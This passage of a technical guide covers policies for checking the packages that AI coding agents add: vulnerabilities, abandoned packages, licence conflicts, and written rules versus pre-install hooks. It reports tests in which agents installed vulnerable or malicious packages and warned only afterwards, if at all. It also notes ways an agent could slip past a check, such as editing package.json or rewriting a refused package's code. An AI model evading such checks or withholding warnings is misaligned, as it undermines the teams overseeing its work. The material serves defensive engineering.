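The next table applies the rule to the three requests flaws, assuming that the project has no others.

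| Pull request | Effect on findings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds requests 2.30.0 to a project that lacks it | Three new | Blocked; the agent can choose 2.33.0 |
| Corrects a spelling mistake in a project that uses 2.30.0 | Three inherited | Allowed; the deadlines continue |
| Updates 2.30.0 to 2.31.0 | One removed, two inherited | Allowed, with a suggestion to use 2.33.0 |
| Downgrades 2.33.0 to 2.30.0 to resolve a conflict | Three new | Blocked |
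| Adds `parceltools`, which brings in the vulnerable `labelparser` | One new | Blocked; the security team decides |
| Adds malware that nobody has reported | None | Allowed by this check |
| Starts calling `extract_zipped_paths()` in a project that uses 2.30.0 | Three inherited, one now reachable | Allowed unless the team adds a reachability check |

The last row shows a real weakness, because the agent has made an old flaw reachable, and therefore dangerous, without changing a dependency. A team that uses reachability analysis should treat a newly reachable flaw as a new one.

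The zero threshold would probably interrupt people less often than one might expect. In the Purdue data, it would have stopped about one in 41 of the agents' choices, but only about one in 300 of all choices was a vulnerable version with no patch. The real number of requests would be higher, because these figures exclude transitive dependencies and some patches would fall outside the approved range or still be in their waiting period. The data also come from 2025, before the number of published flaws doubled.

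## Detecting packages that are no longer maintained

A vulnerability scan won't flag an abandoned package until someone publishes an advisory about it. The Python encryption library `pycrypto` had its last release in 2013. A scan of that release in 2015 would have reported no vulnerabilities, but two flaws became public in 2017 and 2018, and no fixed version appeared on PyPI.

An abandoned package may have nobody to confirm a reported flaw, write an advisory or release a fix. The person who finds the flaw can still request a CVE identifier, but may not bother if nobody answers the report. A clean vulnerability scan is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an abandoned package than for a maintained one.

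Still, abandonment often does no immediate harm. Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023), in *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, interviewed 33 developers who had depended on abandoned packages, and none had experienced a vulnerability in one. Most of the concrete problems they described involved compatibility. One team, for example, could not move from Python 2 to Python 3 until it had replaced a core library. Seven described cases where abandonment had no meaningful effect on their project.

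### Five states that people confuse

| State | Meaning | Prospect of a security fix |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated | The maintainers advise people to stop using a package or version | Possible |
| Archived | The owner has made the repository read-only or closed the registry project to new releases | None, unless the owner reopens it or has moved the work elsewhere |
| End of life | The maintainers have stopped supporting a line of releases, usually on a date they announced | Only in a newer line |
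| Abandoned | The maintainers have stopped work, often without telling anyone | Very unlikely |
| Finished but stable | The package does its job and rarely needs changes, but a maintainer would respond to a serious flaw | Good |

The right response depends on whether one version or the whole package is unmaintained. Version 4.2 of Django, a Python web framework, reached its end of life in April 2026, but the project still publishes newer versions, so an agent that picks 4.2 only needs to switch to a newer one. An agent that picks `pycrypto` needs a different package, because no version of `pycrypto` is maintained.

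The labels are not completely reliable either. Miller and colleagues interviewed a developer who used a package that its maintainers had marked as abandoned but still released security updates for. Abandoned and finished packages are the hardest to tell apart, because both can go years without a change.

### Explicit signals

The best evidence that a package is no longer maintained is a statement from its maintainers or an entry in a curated database. A program can read most of these before installing anything.

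| Signal | What it covers | How a program can read it before installation |
|---|---|---|
| npm deprecation notice | One version or all of them | `npm view request deprecated` prints the notice for the package `request` |
| PyPI status marker | The whole project | From the index data that pip downloads |
| Composer's abandoned flag | The whole package | From the registry entry, which may also name a replacement |
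| RustSec notice | A Rust package | From the RustSec database or OSV |
| Archived GitHub repository | The repository | From GitHub's API, if the package names its repository |
| End-of-life date | A line of releases | Only if someone has put the date in a machine-readable list |
| Statement in the README | Usually the whole project | By searching the text, though a person should check any match |

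npm prints a warning when it installs a deprecated package, but it installs the package anyway. *Deprecation of packages and releases in software ecosystems* (2021) calls this mechanism rudimentary. An agent can easily ignore one warning in a long installation log, so a script should look for the notice first. It should check the exact version, because maintainers sometimes deprecate only old releases. npm also copies the notices into the lockfile, so the lockfile-only command for evaluating new packages will reveal deprecated transitive dependencies too.

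In 2023, Miller and colleagues could not find an equivalent flag on PyPI. PyPI has since adopted a standard that defines four project states: active, deprecated, archived and quarantined. A quarantined project may be dangerous, so a team should treat it as suspected malware, not a maintenance problem.

RustSec, a database of security advisories for Rust packages, also publishes notices about unmaintained packages. The scanner `cargo audit` shows these notices as warnings and does not fail the build by default. OSV imports RustSec's records, so a scanner that uses OSV data may report an unmaintained package as a vulnerability with no fix. The team should apply its maintenance rule to these records, since there is no specific flaw to fix.

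A package can still be maintained even though its repository is archived, because the maintainers may have moved the code. Older releases may still point to the old address, so the script should read the repository address from the newest release.

README files need the most care. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues searched the first ten lines of each README for words such as "deprecated" and "unmaintained". They then checked the matches by hand unless another explicit signal confirmed them. Without that check, the search would wrongly flag a package whose README introduces it as the successor to a deprecated one.

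### Signals that need interpretation

Many maintainers stop working on a package without announcing it. In those cases, a program has to estimate whether the package is still maintained from the date of the last release, the number of commits and replies to issues, and the number of maintainers.

There is no agreed period of inactivity after which a package counts as abandoned. A test from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, flags a project by default after 71 weeks without a commit. According to its documentation, this will also flag finished software. In their npm study, Miller and colleagues counted a package as abandoned only if at least two years of regular work were followed by two years with no contributor activity. They tried allowing a few commits a year during the inactive period, but this wrongly included finished packages that still received occasional maintenance. The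 strict rule was almost always right, but it can't identify an abandoned package until two years after work stops.

Even this rule was unsuitable for 7,124 of the 36,164 widely used packages, about a fifth. The researchers excluded these packages because they never had more than ten recorded activities in any year, too few to distinguish a quiet package from an abandoned one.

The number of maintainers is a better guide to whether a package will stay maintained than to whether it is maintained now. A package with one maintainer may be in excellent condition, but its upkeep depends on that person staying. An earlier study that Miller and colleagues cite found that maintainers had abandoned 16% of popular GitHub projects, and that nobody took over 59% of those.

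Renewed activity can also be a bad sign. The attack on event-stream in 2018 began when its maintainer unknowingly handed the package to a malicious developer, according to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024). A rule based only on recent commits would have rated the package higher after the handover.

### The Scorecard "Maintained" check

Scorecard, a free tool from OpenSSF, runs 18 security checks on a repository and gives each a score from 0 to 10. Its "Maintained" check measures activity over the past 90 days. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard for GitHub Repositories*, write the formula as:

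```text
score = 10 × (commits + issue activity) / (90 / 7)
```

Issue activity means issues and comments from the project's owners, members and collaborators. One activity a week over 90 days, or about 12.86 weeks, is enough for the maximum score. The formula caps the score at 10 and then rounds it. Archived repositories and those less than 90 days old score zero.

The following four imaginary packages are all more than 90 days old, and none has an archived repository.

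| Package | Commits | Issue activity | Before the limit and rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active web framework | 20 | 9 | 22.56 | 10 |
| Finished library that tests whether a number is even | 0 | 1 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Abandoned file parser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neglected library with routine updates | 13 | 2 | 11.67 | 10 |

The finished library's maintainer answered a question within the past 90 days, yet the library scores almost as badly as the abandoned parser. Tsakpinis and colleagues round scores to the nearest whole number, but OpenSSF's tool may round down. In sample output from an older version of the tool, a project with two commits scores 1, while the formula gives 1.56. If the tool still rounds down, the finished library and the abandoned parser both score zero.

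OpenSSF gives a library that tests for even numbers as an example of software that would not normally need maintenance. It says a low score should prompt people to investigate further.

The formula can also make the opposite mistake and rate a neglected library as maintained, because it gives routine commits the same weight as a security fix. Third Bit's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes a "burnout plateau", in which an exhausted maintainer still merges spelling corrections and dependency updates but doesn't respond to anything that requires real thought.

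False alarms would be common. Tsakpinis and colleagues calculated past scores for 3,220 repositories behind the most central PyPI packages, after excluding those that always scored 0 or always scored 10. Between 2021 and 2023, 48% of the scores were between 0 and 2. Repositories with any commits in a year averaged one commit about every 26 days. At that rate, a repository with no issue activity would score 2 or 3. A team that blocked every package scoring below 3 would therefore refuse many of the packages that Python software depends on most.

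The researchers also trained models to predict, up to six months ahead, whether a repository's score would be low, moderate or high. The models were correct about 95% of the time, compared with 46.5% for always guessing the most common level. A harder comparison would be to guess that each repository stays at its current level. The models predict activity, so they will also give finished software a bad rating.

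Automatically enforced rules are better when they test for specific facts. OpenSSF suggests that users who care whether a repository is archived use Scorecard's separate test for that instead of relying on a "Maintained" score.

### How common abandonment is and how developers respond

After exclusions, Miller and colleagues studied 28,100 npm packages, each with at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. About 15% were abandoned during those six years. This is probably an undercount, because the strict activity rule could identify only packages abandoned in the middle two years. Sonatype's 2023 report claimed that 18.6% of packages maintained one year no longer qualified as maintained the next. Miller and colleagues say it is unclear how Sonatype collected its data. The two studies also cover different packages, but judging by the size of the gap, the definition of "maintained"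 probably matters a great deal.

The researchers then looked across GitHub for active projects that directly depended on a package when it was abandoned. Only 18% removed it, and those that did also tended to update their other dependencies regularly.

At any given time, projects were on average 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package if its maintainers had announced that they had stopped working on it. Some of this difference may have other causes, since maintainers who write a notice may also suggest an alternative. But the result fits the earlier interviews, in which developers often had trouble finding guidance.

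Those interviewees usually looked for an alternative that the community already accepted. Others copied or took over the abandoned code, wrote a workaround, or helped to find new maintainers. Some had prepared by keeping all calls to a package in one part of their code, which made the package easier to replace. An agent can also organize its code this way if its instructions require it.

### Why agents may choose abandoned packages

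A model's training data can contain years of code that uses a package and little or no mention that the package was later abandoned. An agent could therefore recommend `pycrypto` for the same reason it recalls an old version number.

It is not clear how often coding agents add unmaintained packages. Singla and colleagues counted vulnerable versions and Sharma and colleagues counted stale ones, but neither count would identify an abandoned package with no advisory. Sharma and colleagues leave rejecting end-of-life packages to future work. Their current tool would accept `pycrypto` 2.6.1 because it is the latest release, and a seven-day waiting period would also allow it.

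Agents can also use deprecated interfaces, meaning functions that the maintainers of an active package advise against using. Checking package names or versions will not find these. In Python, the command `python -W error::DeprecationWarning -m pytest` turns deprecation warnings into errors, so tests that trigger one will normally fail. Tests can also fail because old code in a dependency triggers a warning, so a team should look only at warnings that the agent's change introduced.

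### A decision rule

Explicit signals are usually reliable enough to block a new direct dependency automatically, but a person should judge inferred signals because they are not reliable enough for that. The two-year threshold below follows the npm study, and a team can adjust it.

| Finding about a new direct dependency | Response |
|---|---|
| Every version is deprecated, the project is archived, or a database lists it as unmaintained | Block it and name a replacement |
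| The chosen version is deprecated or past its end of life, but a newer line has support | Block it and name a supported version |
| No release and no commit by a person for two years | Ask a reviewer |
| A new maintainer publishes a release after a long silence | Ask a reviewer |
| A low Scorecard result and no other warning | Allow it |

The check should report unmaintained transitive dependencies without blocking the change. A typical project has so many of these that some will probably be deprecated, and the agent can't replace them. Unmaintained packages that the project already uses need a planned replacement, which the owner can arrange at the next review date.

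*Designing Abandabot*, based on interviews with 22 open-source maintainers, identifies four factors that determine how much an abandoned package matters: how deeply the project relies on it, whether alternatives exist, how important its function is, and outside pressures. When an agent first proposes a package, the project does not rely on it yet, so switching takes very little effort and the reviewer can be stricter than with a package already in use. A small library that only formats text may be acceptable after years without updates, but one that decrypts customer data or reads untrusted files probably isn't.

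A check that rejects an abandoned package should suggest a replacement. Otherwise the agent has to choose again from memory and may pick another abandoned package or invent a name. Sharma and colleagues' tool gives the agent the version to use when it finds a stale one, but when it finds an invented package, it can only prompt the agent to choose a real one.

The replacement also has to be on the approved list. Acme's example policy forbids `pycrypto` and recommends `cryptography` but does not approve it, so an agent that followed the advice would receive a second refusal. Acme should add an entry for `cryptography` and put its name in a separate `replacement` field that the script can read. For existing code, `pycryptodome` may be a better choice because it keeps most of `pycrypto`'s interface.

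People can find candidate replacements in the maintainers' notice or in other projects' changes. For example, *Where to Go Now?* (2023), which studies alternatives to declining npm packages, cites a project that replaced `isomorphic-fetch` with `cross-fetch`. Someone should evaluate a candidate before the script recommends it. The script should send the agent its own message rather than the notice's text, because OWASP warns that anything an agent reads from outside, including a package's changelog, can contain hidden instructions. If nobody has approved a replacement, the message should tell the agent to file a request and stop looking for another package.

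## Detecting incompatible licences

Replacing an abandoned package can create a new problem, because the new package may have a different licence. A licence sets the terms on which copyright holders let other people use, change and share their code. In 2024, the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay over €900,000 for violating the GPL, a common open-source licence, according to *DevLicOps* (Sharma, Wright and colleagues, 2025).

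### What each type of licence requires

Open-source licences differ mainly in how much copyleft they contain. Copyleft requires anyone who passes on a changed or combined version to do so under the same licence.

| Type | Examples | Duty when distributing software that contains the package | Duty when only hosting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, BSD-3-Clause, Apache-2.0 | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | Usually none |
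| Weak copyleft | LGPL-3.0, MPL-2.0 | Share the package's source, including any changes, under its own licence; the rest of the program can have another | Usually none |
| Strong copyleft | GPL-2.0, GPL-3.0 | Release the whole combined program under the same licence, with its source | Usually none |
| Network copyleft | AGPL-3.0 | The same as for strong copyleft | Offer the source of a modified version to the people who use it over the network |

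Copyleft duties normally begin when someone else receives a copy. A company can change a GPL program and use it internally without publishing the result, according to the GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about the GNU Licenses*.

Most popular packages have permissive licences. In *Understanding and Remediating Open-Source License Incompatibilities in the PyPI Ecosystem*, Xu, He and colleagues (2023) found permissive licences on 85.8% of the 5,000 most downloaded PyPI packages and strong copyleft licences on 3.7%. Across all of PyPI, 14.7% of packages had strong copyleft licences, and another 20.4% had no licence the researchers could identify. RedMonk (2026) reports that the permissive share in its GitHub data fell from 82% in 2022 to 73% in 2025, but warns that this could be a sampling effect, since package registry data shows no similar change.

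### Compatibility has a direction

Two licences are compatible if someone can combine a program under one with a program under the other and obey both licences. Compatibility can depend on which licence the combined work will carry. For example, an Apache-2.0 library can go into a GPL-3.0 project, but a GPL-3.0 library can't go into a project that must stay under Apache-2.0. A check therefore has to determine whether the project can be distributed under its own licence with the package included.

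Compatibility also depends on how the components are combined. An MIT project can depend on an LGPL library because the library keeps its own terms inside the larger program. Xu, Ye and colleagues point out in *Small Changes, Big Trouble* (2026) that several earlier detection methods would reject this combination because they require every component to be available under the project's licence.

Two separate programs on the same machine don't need compatible licences. A GPL-licensed compiler or editor also doesn't affect the licence of the code that a developer writes with it, unless it copies part of itself into the output. A GPL package that is only a development tool is therefore usually harmless, as long as the team doesn't ship it with the product.

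### From metadata to a decision

A licence check starts with the resolved dependency tree, as a vulnerability scan does. For each package, it reads the declared licence, confirms it against the licence text, converts it to a standard name and compares that name with the rules.

The declared licence is easy to read but often missing or vague. In Xu, He and colleagues' data from November 2022, 31.9% of PyPI releases had no `license` field. In others, the field contained free text such as "Apache v2", or the whole licence. Only 13.8% had a licence tag from PyPI's fixed list. `python-dateutil`, from Acme's approved list, declares "Dual License", so a program reading the field can't determine whether users may choose one licence or must obey both.

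The next step is to read the licence file inside the package. `pip download --no-deps --only-binary :all: <package>` fetches a Python package without installing it, and a tool such as ScanCode can identify common licence texts. The file should come from the exact release in the lockfile, since the repository's current licence may be newer.

The check then converts each result to an identifier from SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard whose list had 667 licences in July 2025. "Apache v2" becomes `Apache-2.0`. "BSD" can't be converted safely because there are several BSD licences, including an old one whose advertising clause conflicts with the GPL. "GPL" needs a version number and either `-only` or `-or-later`.

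Xu, He and colleagues combined all these sources and still couldn't identify a licence for 14.4% of releases. In a random sample they checked by hand, 323 of the 334 licences their method had identified (96.7%) were correct.

A package can have more than one licence. SPDX expressions join them with `OR` if the user may choose and `AND` if all of them apply. `WITH` adds an exception that relaxes a licence. A script can evaluate the first two with a short set of rules:

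```text
allowed(licence) = licence is on the permitted list
allowed(A OR B)  = allowed(A) or allowed(B)
allowed(A AND B) = allowed(A) and allowed(B)
```

Acme permits MIT, BSD-3-Clause and Apache-2.0, so it would allow `MIT OR GPL-2.0-only` and refuse `MIT AND GPL-2.0-only`. Without brackets, `AND` takes priority over `OR`. A licence with an exception needs its own entry in the permitted list, because the exception can change whether the licence is acceptable. Xu, He and colleagues' data, which ignored exceptions and choices between licences, flagged the project `dvc` over two dependencies. Neither was a real conflict, because one dependency offered a second licence and the other had an exception for linking.

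The licence check also has to cover transitive dependencies. The machine-learning tool `fiftyone` 0.18.0 had an Apache-2.0 licence but depended directly on `ndjson`, which was under GPL-3.0. It also depended on `voxel51-eta`, which brought in `patool`, another GPL-3.0 package. A scan of the manifest alone would have found only `ndjson`.

The last step compares the package's licence with the project's own licence, using a table of compatible licences, and with the organisation's rules, which can be stricter. A proprietary product has no open-source licence to look up in the table, so its check relies mainly on the organisation's rules. The check should read the project's licence from the policy file. If it reads the licence from `package.json`, an agent could hide a conflict by editing one word.

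### An MIT project that distributes a GPL-3.0 library

`halo`, a Python package that displays progress animations, had an MIT licence and depended on `cursor`, which had moved from a permissive licence to GPL-3.0. A licence check reports a conflict in this case because nobody can distribute a work based on GPL-3.0 code under MIT. The developers removed `cursor`, although they could have kept MIT on their own files and released the combination under GPL-3.0, because MIT code can go into a GPL program.

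This result assumes that a program and a library it uses form one work. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, says that they do, whether the library is built into the program or loaded when the program runs. The GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* applies the same view to Perl modules and Java classes, so a Python import presumably counts too. But the FSF is not a judicial body, as the Society for Computers and Law's *GPL* (2007) points out, so its reading is not law. Developers in several of the PyPI disputes argued that a dependency doesn't create a derivative work.

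The argument is stronger for an installer or container image that includes the library than for a package that names it in a manifest and leaves pip to download it. An automatic check should still block both, because a developer who wants to rely on this distinction needs a lawyer's opinion first.

### Apache-2.0 code in a GPL-2.0-only project

A rule that accepts any permissive package in a copyleft project works for MIT packages but wrongly allows Apache-2.0 packages in GPL-2.0 projects. Apache-2.0 ends a user's patent rights if the user sues over patents, and it has a clause on indemnification. The FSF regards both as extra restrictions, which GPL-2.0 forbids.

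If the project's licence identifier is `GPL-2.0-or-later`, its developers can distribute the combination under GPL-3.0, which accepts Apache-2.0 code, but they can't if it is `GPL-2.0-only`. Only the copyright holders can add an exception or allow a later version, and an old project may have hundreds of them.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License v2.0 and GPL Compatibility* reports that, despite the foundation's best efforts, the FSF still considers Apache-2.0 incompatible with GPL-2.0. The foundation nevertheless advises people to follow the copyright holder's wishes. A team therefore can't use one list of permitted licences for every project. Acme's list, for example, would wrongly admit Apache-2.0 packages to a GPL-2.0-only project.

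### An AGPL package behind a hosted service

If an agent adds an AGPL-3.0 package to a web service that runs on the company's own servers, the company may have to share source code with customers who use the service, even though they never receive a copy of it. Section 13 of the AGPL creates this duty only for someone who modifies the program. A GPL-3.0 package used in the same way would normally create no such duty.

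A company that runs an unmodified AGPL database as a separate program probably doesn't have to offer its users the source code. If an agent patches the database, the company has to offer them the patched source. The duty is less clear when the company's service imports an unmodified AGPL library. Under the FSF's view of linking, the library and the service could form one modified work, and the company would have to offer the source of the whole service. A lawyer who rejects that view might conclude that the import creates no such duty.

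Some companies avoid the question by refusing AGPL code, and Sharma, Wright and colleagues cite Google as an example. Under any other policy, the check must take into account how the company delivers the product. A lockfile that includes a GPL library can pass for a hosted service but fail when the company sells a version that customers install themselves. Some tools also can't detect the AGPL's extra duty, because a widely used model of licence terms leaves it out.

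### How common conflicts are and how developers fix them

Xu, He and colleagues checked 271,811 PyPI releases that had dependencies, taking at most one release per package per year.

| Result | All packages | 5,000 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible | 19,772 (7.27%) | 202 (1.96%) |
| Compatible | 114,135 (41.99%) | 5,731 (55.64%) |
| Unknown | 137,904 (50.74%) | 4,349 (42.30%) |

The 7.27% is uncertain because half of the releases had at least one dependency with an unidentified licence and no conflict among their other dependencies. Some of those releases must have conflicts too. The percentage also depends heavily on how a conflict is defined. Xu, He and colleagues cite two earlier studies of npm, which found conflicts in 0.6% and 7.3% of packages. The study that found 7.3% covered more licences and the whole registry.

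The incompatible releases had 46,237 incompatible dependencies in total, and 61.3% of these were transitive. Among popular packages, only 26.0% were transitive, so checking direct dependencies would find most of their conflicts.

The researchers also read developers' discussions of 21 conflicts. The counts below are proposals, and some conflicts drew more than one.

| Remedy | Proposals | Example |
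|---|---|---|
| Switch to another package | 13 | `unidecode` to `text-unidecode` |
| Remove the package and write the code | 8 | `halo` removed `cursor` |
| Change the project's own licence | 3 | `ansible-lint` |
| Ask the package's maintainers to change theirs | 3 | `cftime` moved to MIT |
| Pin a version from before a licence change | 2 | Suggested for `cursor` and `cftime` |

When an agent has only just proposed a package, switching to another one is usually the easiest remedy. Writing a replacement can bring the licence problem back. `halo`'s developers based their replacement on a snippet from Stack Overflow, whose posts have a share-alike licence.

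Xu, He and colleagues built SILENCE, a tool that searches for the smallest change to the dependency tree that removes every licence conflict. It took a median of 14.9 seconds. In 19 past cases, it found every removal, pin and licence change that developers had proposed, but only 2 of their 13 package switches, because its list of equivalent packages was incomplete. The researchers reported nine unresolved conflicts to maintainers. Seven replied, and five of those adopted a suggestion at least in part.

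Its suggested fixes still need a vulnerability scan. One for `fiftyone` pinned the image library `pillow` to 6.2.2, a release from early 2020 with known vulnerabilities.

### When the licence text has been altered

SILENCE can't interpret a licence that differs from the standard versions it knows. Xu, Ye and colleagues examined licence files from 5,990 of the 8,000 most downloaded PyPI packages. Small differences in wording were common, but only about 2% had multiple licences, a custom licence or a substantive change. For example, the licence of `mkl`, an Intel maths library, looks like BSD-3-Clause but forbids modification. Of 2,177 packages that depended on at least one of 54 packages with altered or custom licences, 234 (10.7%) had a licence conflict.

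The researchers' parser, LV-Parser, finds which of 63 standard licences is closest to a given licence and compares the two sentence by sentence. It reuses existing labels for identical sentences and sends only the rest to the language model GPT-4.1. On 74 mostly unusual licences, its average score across 15 kinds of term (accuracy for ten, recall for five) was 0.936, compared with 0.894 for GPT-4.1 without this comparison. Accuracy was lowest, at 0.757, for what the licence lets users do with the code, though the researchers say most of those errors didn't affect compatibility. Recall was lowest, at 0.50, for clauses that allow relicensing under a second licence, but only two of the 74 licences had such a clause.

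A second tool, LV-Compat, uses the parser to check whole dependency trees. In a sample of 75 releases, it found conflicts in 52, while SILENCE found them in 10. The claim that LV-Compat finds 5.2 times as many comes from this comparison. The researchers checked one conflict from each of the 52 releases and confirmed 51, a precision of 0.98. They couldn't measure how many conflicts it missed.

The 5.2 figure would probably be much lower for an ordinary project, because every release in the sample depended on a package from the unusual set. SILENCE also cleared none of the 75. It marked the other 65 as unknown, so a team that blocked unknown licences would have stopped them all. LV-Compat's main advantage is that it left only seven for a person to investigate.

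Lockfiles don't list some licensed material, such as a model or dataset that a package downloads when it runs. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) tested an agent that checks this material as well as software libraries. The agent scored 87% on F1, which combines precision and recall, but developers had confirmed only 11 of the 60 conflicts it reported.

### Licensed code that a model reproduces

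All these checks examine packages. A model can also reproduce code memorised from its training data, and no manifest, lockfile or package licence shows where that code came from.

*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models and found that even the best produced code strikingly similar to existing open-source code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most models gave no licence information when the original was copyleft. These models are two years old, so the rates are not a reliable estimate for current agents.

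Vaughan (2026), in *Agent-Generated Code and Open Source Licence Compliance*, reports that the audit company Black Duck found licence conflicts in 68% of 947 commercial codebases and blamed the increase mainly on AI assistants. This figure is harder to interpret than earlier ones because Black Duck sells licence scanning and the 68% covers whole codebases, not just code or packages that an agent added.

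No published study seems to have examined the licences of packages that agents select. Twist and Zhang found that agents use a surprisingly diverse set of libraries but did not report the libraries' licences. If agents mostly choose popular packages, strong copyleft licences should be fairly rare among the packages they choose directly.

A team that worries about reproduced code needs a snippet scanner, which compares generated code with an index of open-source code. The model vendor's promise to cover legal claims is not a reliable substitute. Sharma, Wright and colleagues found that almost all the promises they read excluded code that the customer had modified or combined with other products, and developers do both constantly.

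An agent can also copy a refused package's code by reading its source and rewriting it. The GNU Project treats a translation into another programming language as a modified version, still under the original licence. It is unsettled whether a looser AI rewrite counts as independent work, and *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that no court has ruled on this question in cases where the AI was given the original code. After a licence refusal, the agent should therefore write any replacement from a description of the task, without opening the package.

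### Missing, unknown and changed licences

The check should refuse a package that has no licence until the maintainer adds one. Copyright applies by default, so uploading code to a registry does not by itself give the public a general right to copy or redistribute it.

An "unknown" result often means only that the program couldn't read the licence information. Even among popular packages, 42% of releases had an unknown result, so sending each one to a lawyer would be impractical. A developer can settle many of them by reading the licence file, and should record the answer with the package's version and hash so that nobody has to repeat the work.

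| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| No declared licence, but a standard licence file | Use the file and record the result |
| "BSD" or "GPL" with no version | Read the file; refuse the package if it doesn't settle the question |
| The declared licence and the file disagree | Hold the package and ask the maintainer |
| Altered or custom text | Send it to whoever handles legal questions |
| No licence anywhere | Refuse |
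| A different licence from the last approved version | Hold the update and repeat the comparison |

Licences change often enough to be worth checking at every update. About 11% of the most downloaded PyPI packages had changed licence at least once. Most changes were to a licence of the same type, and only 8.6% were to a stricter type.

A new licence normally applies only to the versions released under it, so a project can often stay on the last version with the old terms. The project will then miss later security fixes, so the team should treat that version as end-of-life and plan a replacement before the next security advisory appears.

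## Instructions and pre-install hooks inside the agent's harness

A team can put its rules about which packages, versions and licences an agent may add in the model's instructions, or enforce them with a hook, a program that the harness runs before a command or file edit. Instructions take a few minutes to write, but the model may not follow them. A hook can block a change regardless of the model's output, though it takes more work to set up.

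### Written rules

Most harnesses load an instruction file and add its text to the model's prompt. Claude Code uses `CLAUDE.md`, Codex uses `AGENTS.md`, and Cursor and Copilot have their own formats. OpenSSF (2025) published sample instructions for these files. The ones on dependencies are to use well-known libraries, avoid an obscure package when the standard library can do the job, install through the official package manager, and prefer the latest stable release (which can conflict with a waiting period).

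OpenSSF bases this advice on expert opinion and published literature, and invites people to experiment with it. OpenSSF warns against copying the whole sample, because irrelevant rules can lead the model to write unnecessary or incorrect code.

One sample rule prohibits the agent from adding dependencies that may be malicious or hallucinated. It probably achieves little by itself, because a model that invents a package name usually has no sign that the name is wrong. A rule that specifies an action is easier to follow. For example, SafeDep's *Secure Vibe Coding with AI Agents* suggests a line in `CLAUDE.md` instructing the agent to call the company's package checker before installing anything.

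The agent can still fail to call the checker, or check too few packages. In SafeDep's demonstration, Claude Code installed eight libraries, which raised the number of packages in the project from 8 to 165. An agent that checked only those eight libraries would have missed about 150 other new packages.

Instruction files can also go out of date. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories and found that 58% had only one commit, though some of those files were new. Still, a team shouldn't write package versions into an instruction file, because people may forget to update them.

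### Agents install the vulnerable versions they are given

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested what agents do without a security rule. They ran nine pairings of seven models with four harnesses (Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor). One of the seven models was Cursor's automatic setting, which picks a model for each request.

Bagmar and Saraf had each agent set up a Python project and install its dependencies. The requirements file pinned a popular package to a version with a published vulnerability. They used ten packages, including requests 2.30.0, and tested each one three times per pair. Each of the nine pairs installed the vulnerable version in all 30 of its runs.

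The result shows that a team can't expect an agent to screen existing dependencies without being asked. It doesn't show that agents always choose vulnerable versions, because the project had already chosen the version and the agent followed the user's instructions. In the Purdue data on agents' pull requests, agents chose vulnerable versions at a rate of only 2.46%. Bagmar and Saraf also had no human group for comparison, and a developer who ran the same install command without checking would have installed the same vulnerable version.

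### A prompt helps only with the fault it names

Bagmar and Saraf then added security instructions to the prompt. They gave three Codex models two problems, an untrusted package source and a vulnerable version of `urllib3`, and ran each model five times at each level of instruction.

| Instruction | Caught the untrusted source | Caught the vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
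| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Detailed rule about trusted sources | 93% | 0% |

The instructions about package sources worked well, but they had no effect on which versions the model installed. In one run, the model wrote that the version was "quite old" and installed it anyway.

With the same version of `urllib3`, instructing Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every pinned version against known vulnerabilities raised refusals from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10. That test covered one model and one package, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere. A model's training data doesn't include advisories published after its cutoff, so the instruction should tell the agent to run a scanner, not just to think about vulnerabilities.

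The harness affects the result too. Claude Opus 4.8 caught one untrusted source in all 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 caught a different untrusted source in all 10 runs with Copilot CLI, but in none with Claude Code. A team that switches harnesses should test its written rules again, even if it keeps the same model.

For Acme, the imaginary company from the example policy file, the instruction file could contain these rules:

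```markdown
- Before adding a package, check the standard library and the
  existing dependencies.
- Add packages with the install command. Do not type a version
  from memory.
- For GitHub Actions, look up the releases before writing a version.
- Before installing from an existing manifest, scan it for known
  vulnerabilities. If the scan finds any, stop and report them.
- If the package manager cannot find a version, the release may be
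  too new. Do not override the waiting period.
- If the package check refuses a change, follow its message or file
  a request. Do not look for another way to install the package.
```

These rules should reduce the number of changes that a hook has to block. They don't replace the hook.

### Why a warning after installation did not count

Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and 15 of 30 with Copilot CLI, but only after it had installed the package. The other seven model-harness pairs never mentioned the vulnerability. Bagmar and Saraf counted all these runs as failures, because installing a package can run its code and a later warning cannot undo that.

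This is clearly the right way to count malicious packages. It is rather strict for a vulnerable version of a legitimate package, as Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge, because the flaw is harmless until the program uses the affected code. Somebody who reads the warning can still change the version before release, but with an autonomous agent there may be nobody reading it.

A model may also fail to pass on a warning that the package manager prints. In another test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each installed 20 vulnerable versions in Python, Rust and npm projects. pip and Cargo print no advisories during installation, and neither model mentioned any vulnerabilities in the Python or Rust projects. npm prints an audit report after installing. Opus passed the warning on in all 20 npm runs, but GPT-5.5 did so in only one. A team that wants to act on npm's report should have a script read it.

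Asking the agent for a review after installation works better. In one test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all 10 runs, then identified it in all 10 when the user asked for a quick security review. The package's code had already run by then, so the review could only limit the damage.

### How a hook blocks a change

A hook acts between the model's request and the harness carrying it out:

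1. The model asks the harness to run a command or edit a file.
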